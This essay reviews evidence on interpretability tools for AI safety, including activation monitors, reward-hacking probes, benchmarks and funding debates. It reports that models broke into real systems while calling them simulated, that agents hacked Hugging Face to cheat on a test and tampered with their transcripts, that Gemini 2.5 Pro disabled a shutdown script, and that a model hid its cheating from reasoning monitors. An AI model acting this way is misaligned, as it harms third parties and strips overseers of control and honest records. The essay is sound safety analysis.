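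| Method | Result for Mythos 5 | Uses activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Show each tool output to a separate copy of the model | The copies judged 79% to come from real systems; during the incident, the model clearly said so for about 1% of its actions | No |
| Rerun key moments with stronger signs that the internet is real | The model acknowledged the possibility more often but went ahead about as often | No |
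| Tell the model that its answer about possible harm is private | It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% | No |
| Look for words of doubt in the activations | They were elevated at 11.6% of positions where the model called the internet simulated, compared with 8.2% in a control | Yes |
| Translate the activations with an NLA | The explanations indicated that the internet was real during 44 of 234 actions where the model called it simulated | Yes |

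The fourth method, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word, such as "perhaps". The last two results suggest that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own, and trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

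NLA explanations are hard to interpret because an activation can contain evidence about a website without the model having drawn a conclusion from it. At one point Mythos 5 called a payment page simulated, while the NLA's explanation described a real page loading. The activation may have represented features of a real page, or the model may have believed the page was real. Also, if an NLA wrongly indicated "real" 15% of the time, it would do so in about 35 of 234 actions, so a count of 44 would be hard to distinguish from error.

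The NLA also described some of the model's later answers as rationalisations. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so "building a justification" might only describe that text.

Anthropic had a better comparison for a second model, an unreleased research model. When researchers asked it whether it would proceed against a target it knew to be real, it usually said no and then continued anyway. The NLA gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. This contrast makes the signal more believable, but it was absent from 95% of the answers where they might have expected it.

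In the third case, the researchers could learn the essential facts from the transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, and almost never checked. When researchers added a notice that access was forbidden, the model attacked much less often.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic added tests based on them, strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments, and set new requirements for outside companies that run models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The break-ins alone were enough reason for all of these changes. Anthropic had also found the incidents by searching text. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some that it should have covered, and the company later scanned about 481 million, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked most relevant.

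### Why monitor activations as well as text?

The Mythos 5 incident also gives the best argument for monitors that read a model's internals. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, one type that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the reasoning that the internet was simulated and nobody was at risk. Other text-based defences did better. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents.

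A monitor could also examine only what the tools returned, without the model's reasoning. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw that evidence in isolation, they recognised most of it as real. So a monitor can be hard to mislead in this way even without access to activations.

Transcripts are also unreliable if a model can alter them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how to cheat on a test. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), models involved in the incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. An investigator with only an altered transcript could miss the misconduct. A monitor that read activations during the run would provide an independent record, as long as the agents couldn't alter that too.

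Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

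This is the strongest evidence of adoption, because a company is using the tools on real traffic rather than in a case study. But monitoring at that scale requires a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose 10 in a million conversations involve serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. For every million conversations, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct. Such a monitor could still be used to select conversations for a second system to examine, but a company couldn't safely block users or stop agents based on its alerts alone.

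### Goodfire's probes for cheating

Goodfire's monitor for reward hacking uses simpler tools. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by a method its designers didn't intend, such as copying the answers or exploiting a fault in the grader. Goodfire's researchers used simple, artificial examples of code to find a difference-of-means direction for reward hacking, and built probes that can monitor a model while it works.

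To check what the direction represented, they looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another described a program that hid information in images so that it could cheat. These passages suggest that the direction represents something broader than faulty code. But inferring meaning from the strongest examples misled researchers who labelled neurons in BERT, so the probe's performance on new data is better evidence.

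Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three tests of AI agents. It reports that the probes worked well on data outside their training set and caught cases that a language model reading the agents' reasoning missed.

A probe can catch cases that a language model misses and still be the worse monitor overall. Suppose that, out of 100 cases of cheating, the language model catches 80 and the probe catches 60, including 10 that the language model missed. Together they catch 90, so the probe would be worth adding but would be a poor replacement. The false-alarm rate also matters, especially when cheating is so common. When 96% of attempts involve cheating, a monitor that flags every attempt will be right 96% of the time.

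The comparison also depends on how cheating is defined. Goodfire's examples include models recognising that they are in a test, reasoning about hidden checks, and reproducing a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. Some developers might count only the last as misconduct. If a probe and a language model use different definitions, some apparent misses will come from that difference.

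The probe needs far less compute than a second language model. For an activation of 5,000 numbers, it does about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a language model with 10 billion parameters does roughly 10 billion. Goodfire calls using a second model slow and prohibitively expensive at the scale of modern agents. A developer could reduce that expense by running the probe on everything and sending only suspicious passages to a language model.

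Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training when a model cheats and to find impossible tasks or faulty graders that encourage cheating. Either use would change how a developer handles a model. In September 2026, Goodfire was still researching how well such interventions would reduce cheating, so the published evidence was about detection.

### What an outside reviewer credited

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. A later claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this later claim with its assessment of the models' alignment and three arguments based on earlier models and its training methods.

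METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

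The review was relatively brief, and the reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, though it made no redactions. The reviewers were judging a whole safety argument, so their conclusion isn't a direct test of interpretability. But a scan as reliable as the one Amodei promised would have given them grounds to trust that the models were aligned. Without such a scan, the case for low risk depends largely on what the models can't yet do, so it will weaken as they become more capable.

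### Who reports the successes?

The companies that built the tools have reported nearly all of these successes. Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders, used them on its own models, and decided which examples to publish. Goodfire sells interpretability products and published the results for its own probes. An unsuccessful audit gives a company less to write about, so the published cases probably make the tools look more useful than they usually are.

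Anthropic has also published unfavorable findings about its tools and models. It withdrew its first interpretation of the cybersecurity incidents, called its activation evidence inconclusive, and admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. It has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, along with NLA training code and trained NLAs for several open models.

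By September 2026, METR was also conducting an outside investigation of the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers an initial eight weeks and gives investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anyone can now reread what Mythos 5 wrote and dispute Anthropic's interpretation. Repeating the NLA analysis is harder because it requires the model's activations, and only Anthropic has the weights.

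## What would a fair test look like?

Companies that build interpretability tools have chosen most of the published success stories, so settling the argument requires tests whose rules are fixed in advance. In 2023, Casper proposed that such tests measure how well a tool helps someone predict how a system will behave on unfamiliar inputs, control the system by editing it, or replace it with something simpler that does the same job.

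Casper's example was a neuron that seems to detect dogs. A synthetic picture that activates the neuron and looks like a dog gives a researcher only a hypothesis. Finding that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to others is better evidence, but the neuron could still be doing something more complicated. Casper would be impressed if removing the neuron stopped the network from recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of photograph, and changed nothing else.

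To see how often researchers met this standard, Casper looked up every 2021 paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. He judged that none of the four he found had connected its method to a practical use. Four papers is a small sample. Even if half of all interpretability papers met the standard, four picked at random would all fail it one time in 16. Casper also objected that researchers usually invent their own measures, which lets them pick ones that make their methods look good. Researchers who use a shared benchmark can't choose their measures this way.

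### Locating circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular variable. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four main tasks. Two of the tasks, choosing the indirect object and simple arithmetic, were already heavily studied. The other two, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, were less familiar, which makes it harder for methods tuned to famous examples to succeed. The final scores come from a private test set.

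In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections inside a model by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections and gives the rest the values they would have on a different prompt with a different answer. It then measures g, how strongly the model prefers the original prompt's answer to the other one:

faithfulness = (g_circuit − g_empty) / (g_model − g_empty)

Suppose the full model has g = 4, and replacing every connection gives g = −4. If a circuit with 1% of the connections has g = 2, its faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out parts of the model that push towards the wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate two measures over ten circuit sizes. One increases with faithfulness, and the other is the average distance from 100%, so lower is better.

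The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. Its distance score was 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where random circuits scored 0.75, and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama, where random circuits scored 0.74.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the right connections highest. On this check, guessing averages 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71 and a closely related method scored 0.81. Replacing connections one at a time and measuring the exact effect scored only 0.28. The same procedure had produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, so a faithful circuit is not always the correct one.

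The second track tests claims about what part of an activation represents. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. If so, replacing the part of its activation that supposedly represents the carry with the same part from its activation on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such replacements that have the predicted effect, averaged over layers.

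| Variable | Model | Directions learned with supervision | Plain neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a colour question | Gemma 2 2B | 95 | 89 | 76 | 62 |
| Position of that answer in the list | Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Answer to an easy science question | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
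| Carried 1 in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |

"Plain neurons" here means single numbers in the activation, without any dictionary. The same procedure selected which neurons or SAE features to replace, so the comparison is fair, and SAE features were usually no better and often worse. The supervised method, distributed alignment search, had an advantage because it learned its directions by maximising this score. The low scores for carrying may mean that the models don't carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seems to add by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit.

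Mueller and colleagues conclude that the field has made real progress, and the large gap between the best methods and random circuits supports this conclusion. But researchers had named every variable in the second track in advance, so the results don't show how well SAEs find variables that nobody has thought of, which is the use their defenders now emphasise.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders with one another

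*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Most researchers had judged new designs by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* includes that measure and seven others. Some check whether a language model can describe a feature, or whether single features match known concepts. Others test whether the SAE separates concepts cleanly. In one of these, changing the right features should make a model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

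Reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure, was a poor guide to the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific concepts at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some other designs but separated concepts much better. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction for every design but made most designs worse at separating concepts, so a team that measured only reconstruction would have missed the decline.

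This helps someone who has already decided to use an SAE, but it doesn't show whether they should use one. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. They kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover a wide range of criteria. If five SAEs score between 60 and 70 on a task where a linear probe scores 90, the ranking of the five matters little to an engineer.

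*MIB* has a different limitation. Only interpretability methods can locate a circuit, so the benchmark can't compare them with other methods, and the value of a win depends on whether someone can use the circuit. Mueller and colleagues describe any benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and Casper's standard is closer to what a safety engineer would consider important.

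AxBench and AuditBench are fairer tests of usefulness because they compare interpretability tools with prompting or ordinary conversation. The trojan benchmark tests prediction, the first use Casper lists, but it compared interpretability tools only with one another. Almost nobody has tested the third use, replacing a network with something simpler. The formula that Nanda's team found for modular addition comes closest, but it describes a network with only one layer.

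### Start with the goal and the simplest method

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends choosing a test before choosing a tool. The team starts with a safety goal, which it calls a North Star, such as detecting hidden goals in future models. Those models don't exist yet, so researchers need a proxy task, a measurable stand-in they can study now, such as finding a goal planted in a current model. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would persuade the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

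They then start with the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. They develop a new method only if those fail.

The team followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when directly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They had planned to use more complicated tools if the simple ones failed, but didn't need them.

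The team's own work on SAEs went less well. The team spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned more from practical tests that could disprove its predictions, such as detecting harmful requests, where the predictions failed.

### Where should interpretability win?

In 2025, Marks proposed a way to choose tasks. Ordinary machine learning uses examples and judgements of a model's outputs to train it to behave as intended. If people can reliably produce and recognise a problem, such as flattery, they can usually train it away. Marks therefore expects interpretability to do better than ordinary machine learning only where developers can't judge the outputs or can't get the right examples. He counts a method as interpretability only if it relies on a person's understanding of the model's internals, which excludes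 a probe used only as an alarm.

Suppose, for example, that every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B. A classifier can get a perfect score by recognising the hospital, and nobody could tell from its answers or the labels. Collecting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Someone who could see which features the classifier used might instead switch off the ones that identify the hospital, much as Marks and colleagues' SHIFT method removed gender-related features from a classifier of professions.

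A more safety-relevant version concerns what a language model learns from training. Models trained to write insecure code can become misaligned in other ways. Helena Casademunt and colleagues tried to prevent this without changing the training data, by removing directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. Marks reported that the models still learned to write insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned than normally trained models.

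The principle fits much of the earlier evidence. SAEs did worse than probes at detecting harmful requests, where DeepMind had thousands of labels, while SHIFT succeeded where the labels were ambiguous. But Marks knew about both results when he proposed the principle, so new tasks would be a better test. He also advises developers to try harder to get good data before turning to interpretability, because getting the data is often simpler.

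### Can understanding have a score?

The researcher Zach Furman objects to interpretability borrowing the habits of benchmark-driven research. Engineers building an image classifier can be careless about why a method works, because measuring the classifier's accuracy soon exposes a bad idea. Interpretability researchers have no comparable measure of whether they have understood a network. Furman points to a study in which researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor whose design was completely known. The methods produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip worked.

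One reply is to test methods on systems where the answer is known, as that study did with the chip and Mueller and colleagues did with their planted circuit. Furman supports such tests but doesn't think they can replace ordinary scientific caution. A method that recovers a planted circuit might still fail on one that developed naturally.

A benchmark can build in some of that caution by including an untrained model, which would reveal methods that report findings even when the model has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights and looked for patterns in its activations that matched whether a review was positive. Some appeared statistically significant when they didn't correct for the number of patterns they had checked.

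DeepMind's team also argues that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. If researchers think they know why a model deceives, they can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it. If they think one direction controls whether a model refuses requests, they can predict that removing that direction will make the model comply. The team considers a successful prediction about behaviour better evidence than a claim that a feature looks meaningful and has some causal effect.

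### Does scoring results discourage explanation?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that this approach will gradually push understanding aside. According to the essay, interpretability is judged both on what it teaches about how a model works and on how much it improves a practical result. Researchers who study internals do extra work but must compete with people who skip it. The essay predicts that the surviving projects will be those that improve practical results, whether or not they explain anything.

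The essay uses the natural language autoencoder as its example because nobody can trace the autoencoder's explanations to particular parts of an activation, and the explanations may describe thoughts the model never had. The author concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to practical results.

The history of induction heads gives this worry some support. A practical test run when researchers discovered them would have missed their value, because the better model designs that Potts credits to the discovery came later.

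DeepMind's team judges new methods and new explanations by different standards. A method has to beat simpler ones, while an explanation has to make correct, nontrivial predictions. A benchmark could likewise score usefulness and explanation separately, so that a tool that finds faults without explaining them gets credit only for finding them.

### When the proxy becomes the target

Any score can also become misleading when people try too hard to raise it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a test full of these admissions but miss every lie told without one.

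Something similar may already be happening on *MIB*. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a contest in which one team added nonlinear steps to the benchmark's supervised method for locating variables. On Llama, the average score for locating the variable for a city's continent rose from 75 to 83. But a sufficiently flexible method can learn to compute a variable that the model never uses. Arad and colleagues warn that researchers need more checks to tell whether a method has found a variable in the model or computed its own. The private test set doesn't settle this, because a method that computes the variable may do so on new examples too.

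A simpler version of the team's method, with much less flexibility in constructing variables, scored 84 on the same task. This makes it less likely that flexibility alone explains the gain, but it doesn't prove that the variable is real.

Another safeguard is to tune an intervention without using the outcome the test is meant to measure. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, researchers could legitimately look for the vector that suppressed awareness best. Choosing the vector that produced the most misbehaviour might have created the misbehaviour they were trying to measure.

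### One test in detail

A fair test should use a task where both interpretability and its rivals have a real chance of winning. Finding unknown faults in a model is a good candidate. AuditBench came close, but its agents could make ten guesses and every model had a fault, so they lost little by making unfounded guesses.

An independent organiser could take 150 copies of one open model and plant a different fault in each of 100 copies. Each fault would appear only in rare situations, such as giving unsafe medical advice to users who seem unlikely to check it. The other 50 copies would receive the same amount of training on harmless data. For each copy, an auditor would decide whether it had a fault, describe any fault in a single answer, and predict how the copy would respond to 20 new prompts.

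The auditor would be the same language model agent throughout, working with four sets of tools:

| Condition | What the agent can use |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Conversation, text completion, written reasoning and further training of the model |
| Simple internals | All of the above, plus probes, steering vectors and natural language autoencoders |
| Mechanistic | All of the above, plus SAEs and attribution graphs |
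| Placebo | The same as the mechanistic condition, but with the descriptions of features shuffled |

The placebo matters because a list of features might help an agent just by suggesting things to ask about. In the first round, the agent wouldn't have the training data in any condition, since searching it was enough to solve an earlier auditing game. Real developers do have that data, so a second round should provide it in every condition.

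Each audit would have a budget of 50 hours on one H100 chip, including a share of the time needed to build the tools. If one cross-layer transcoder worked for all 150 copies, the 3,800 hours of training that Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a 9-billion-parameter model would come to about 25 hours per copy, or half the budget. An agent without the transcoder could use those hours for more conversations.

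The people who planted the faults would take no part in the audits, and the agents wouldn't know how many copies were faulty. Graders wouldn't know which tools the agent had used. Researchers would use separate practice models to choose technical settings, such as which layer to read, and would publish those settings before the test began.

With 100 faulty copies and a success rate of around 50%, chance would typically move the difference between two conditions by about 7 percentage points. A lead of 15 points would therefore be good evidence of a real advantage, while a lead of zero or less would make a true advantage of 15 points unlikely. A condition would qualify only if the agent flagged no more than 5 of the 50 harmless copies as faulty, so that it couldn't win by flagging every copy.

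| Result | Whose case it would strengthen |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic tools lead both simple internals and the placebo by at least 15 points | Defenders who think that explaining a model's internals helps to find faults |
| Simple internals lead outputs by at least 15 points, and mechanistic tools add nothing | Hendrycks and others who favour working with internals without tracing circuits |
| Neither simple internals nor mechanistic tools lead outputs | Segerie, who suspected that most safety work is better done without interpretability |
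| The leads fall between 0 and 15 points | Neither side, until someone repeats the test with more models |

The 20 predictions would measure understanding separately. If mechanistic tools found no more faults than the others but led to clearly better predictions, critics could still say that the tools hadn't improved fault-finding, but defenders would have evidence of understanding that the main score missed.

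## Does a weak record justify moving effort elsewhere?

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from mechanistic interpretability's record that it should get fewer resources and that people who plan for AI safety should "assume it will not work out". They would allow some exploration to continue, but they think results should determine how much attention the field gets, rather than the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers.

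Deciding not to rely on interpretability in a safety plan takes less evidence than deciding to move funding elsewhere. A plan shouldn't depend on a tool that has only a 20% chance of working, but a funder might still pay to develop it if success would be valuable enough.

### How far should a poor record move a belief?

A small calculation shows how the reasoning works. Its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a funder gives the field a 30% chance of eventually producing tools that safety engineers depend on. The funder thinks a record as poor as this one is 60% likely if the field is going to succeed, since useful results often come late, and 95% likely if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

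P(success | record) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 21%

Of 1,000 such fields, 300 would succeed, and 180 of those would have a poor record at this stage. Of the 700 that would fail, 665 would have a poor record. So 180 of the 845 fields with poor records would still succeed. A poor record therefore lowers the funder's estimate of the chance of success from 30% to about 21%, which is a reason to spend less but not to treat the question as settled.

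The result depends heavily on the 60%, and that figure depends on how long researchers have been trying. If a field that will eventually succeed has a 10% chance each year of getting its first clear success, the chance that it has none after five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. After 15 years it is 21%.

| When the clock starts | Years to 2025 | Chance of no success yet, if the field will succeed | Revised chance of success |
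|---|---|---|---|
| Olah coins "mechanistic interpretability" | 5 | 59% | 21% |
| Feature visualisation, as Hendrycks and Hiscott date it | 10 | 35% | 14% |
| "The past decade and a half", their longest count | 15 | 21% | 8% |

Critics and defenders each have to count successes and failures from a single starting date. A 15-year record includes the image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus improved in 2013, which Potts lists as a success, as well as the saliency maps that failed their tests in 2018. Both are excluded if the record starts in 2020.

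Counting years also overstates how much work has gone into the field. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin. If it had started with ten people in 2020 and doubled every year, it would have had 320 in 2025, and about half of all the work would have been done in that last year. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention "millions of dollars", which is little compared with what companies spend on building models.

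A poor record is also weaker evidence if researchers were using the wrong method. Cammarata argues that researchers spent years trying to untangle networks they could have studied directly. If that is right, disappointing results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are little evidence of what studying neurons would achieve. Raising the 60% in the calculation to 85% gives a revised chance of 28%, barely below the starting point.

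The record has also changed since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote. Suppose the funder thinks the results of the following 18 months, including monitors in production, were twice as likely if the field will succeed as if it will fail. That would raise the funder's probability of success from 21% to 35%. But some of the best recent results came from natural language autoencoders, which don't explain any circuits, so a funder betting specifically on circuits should give those results less weight.

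Nanda doubts that anyone can make such forecasts well. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he predicts that the field will never be truly reliable but calls forecasting research progress "a highly questionable endeavour". He doesn't feel able to reason about what would happen if large numbers of highly capable AI systems did the research. He told Wiblin that interpretability might benefit more than most research from automation, because many projects need little computing power, which would become the main constraint if AI agents made researchers' labour cheap.

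### What would the same people do instead?

Even with an accurate probability of success, how much to spend depends on what else the money could fund. Suppose success would be worth 10 units to safety, so that the fall from 30% to 21% lowers a project's expected value from 3 units to 2.1. The poor record then changes the decision only if the funder's next best project is worth between 2.1 and 3 units. If that alternative is worth less, the money should stay where it is, and if it is worth more, the alternative was the better choice even at 30%.

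Nanda thinks interpretability attracts too many people compared with other safety research, partly because of its appealing puzzles and good teaching materials. He names AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that might be misaligned, as an area where newcomers have fewer ways to get started. But he warns against treating researchers as interchangeable. His reasoning supports redirecting newcomers before moving specialists, since he expects that he would be much less effective in another field and advises people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected one.

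He also says his estimate of the field's expected value hasn't fallen substantially, though he thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Few people work on interpretability. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* estimates that 30 to 60 work on other kinds of interpretability, including pragmatic work. If half of the reverse engineers switched to these other kinds, the number working on them would more than double, so the first people to switch would probably add more than those who switched later.

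The effort could also move to closely related work. On the same day as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team at Google DeepMind published a list of projects that interpretability researchers could take up next. They include building monitors that use probes and need little compute, finding ways to influence what a model learns in training, and investigating apparent misconduct. If a model introduces a security hole into monitoring code, for example, its developer needs to know whether it was scheming or confused. Finding evidence about one incident is much easier than proving that a model is aligned, so partial understanding can be enough.

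The list also includes work on models that reason in writing before they answer, which the team considers extremely neglected. Most mechanistic methods study how a model computes one token, but a chain of reasoning can contain thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random. One new method finds the important sentences by having the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the model reaches the right answer 40 times without the sentence and 85 times with it, the sentence mattered. This method doesn't read activations, but researchers can then examine the model's internals at the sentence it picks out.

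### Potts on fields that people once dismissed

Potts is wary of dismissing a whole field because he has seen such dismissals turn out to be wrong. Researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end and regarded language generation as a niche topic. Reinforcement learning went from unfashionable to central within months in 2022. He would rather judge interpretability claim by claim, since a confident dismissal could steer people away from something important.

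These examples show that a field's poor reputation can be wrong, but not how often it is. They are all fields that recovered, and people rarely talk about the ones that didn't. If 50 fields had looked like dead ends and four had recovered, Potts could give the same four examples, though only 8% of those fields would have recovered.

Potts's reply to the view that analysis is overrated doesn't depend on these examples. Some engineers think continued trial and error will improve models more efficiently than stopping to look for theories. Potts calls this position "wait and see" and says that anyone who holds it should hope somebody else is doing the theoretical work. He also rejects the idea that designs based on understanding will always lose to simple methods with more computing power. Researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order, found faults in the original scheme that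 more computing power alone would not have fixed, and designed replacements that helped models handle much longer texts.

Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely mainly on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. His position is close to the advice to plan as though interpretability won't work, except that he would not cut its funding.

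He also recommends that the field diversify away from AI safety. Interpretability is useful in other areas, such as linguistics and cognitive science, and a funder interested in those has less reason to care about its safety record. These uses are a reason to fund the research, but they don't justify its share of a safety budget.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the field's most ambitious goal, which is to understand models fully. He compares this to finding a software fault with a debugger, which pauses the program and shows everything it is doing, rather than printing a few values and guessing from them. A debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would help most where behaviour can't settle the question, such as whether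 a model is scheming.

His other argument is that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future models. Knowing the reason would give them a better idea of which changes to the model would break it.

Gao disputes that there has been little progress. The 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. Gao's team trained new models in which most connections are absent, and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity in them with about six channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity on general text rather than on sentences written for the task.

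Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team built models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. Neurons chosen at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models.

Gao's argument challenges how Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the field. If researchers have to understand small models before large ones, they should expect to lack useful tools at this stage, even if the programme is going to succeed. But the same reasoning could be used to excuse a lack of tools indefinitely, so the programme needs milestones that it could miss. Gao suggests building a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also says that every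 current method scores zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding, which leaves plenty of room to show improvement.

One commenter replied that no person could fully understand a model, because it absorbs too much of the world's detail. They argued that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. They had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because networks compensate when researchers disable a component. The commenter still wanted the research portfolio to include ambitious work, because it might produce new tools and might apply to very different AI systems.

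The other difficulty is time. A supporter of Gao's position suggested judging such research by whether it could produce something useful after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI systems to be improving themselves within a few years. If he is right, a ten-year programme will finish too late for the first dangerous systems unless AI also speeds it up.

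### When written reasoning becomes harder to read

Many critics assumed that safety researchers could instead do something simpler and read the reasoning that models write before they answer. Segerie thought this was more promising than interpretability, and Nanda thought it was an easier place to start.

Nanda gave Wiblin a reason why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. A model with 100 layers can carry out at most about 100 steps in sequence before it produces a token. It can then start again from the first layer with that token as an intermediate result, so a long chain of reasoning can include millions of steps. A complicated plan is therefore hard to carry out without writing some of it down.

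He also called this arrangement "very fragile". After OpenAI researchers trained a model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, it still cheated on programming tasks but stopped mentioning it. The Google DeepMind team expects developers to eventually move to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because numbers can carry more information. People could then read the reasoning only if someone could translate the numbers.

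By late 2026, monitorability had begun to decline in models that still reason in words. Lindsey cites findings about Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra as a reason to develop monitors that use activations. Mowshowitz called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. After details of Astra's design leaked, Pachocki tried to correct misunderstandings that might have led other companies to sacrifice readable reasoning to compete.

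This raises the value of reading a model's internals even if the tools don't improve. Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning catches 90 of 100 serious incidents, and a monitor that reads activations catches half of the incidents the first one misses, which is five. If the first monitor later catches only 50, the second catches 25 of the rest, so it is five times as valuable even though it works no better. A funder who judged it by its earlier record would undervalue it.

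The argument supports white-box methods in general, and most of those already in use don't require circuits. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The argument would equally support representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

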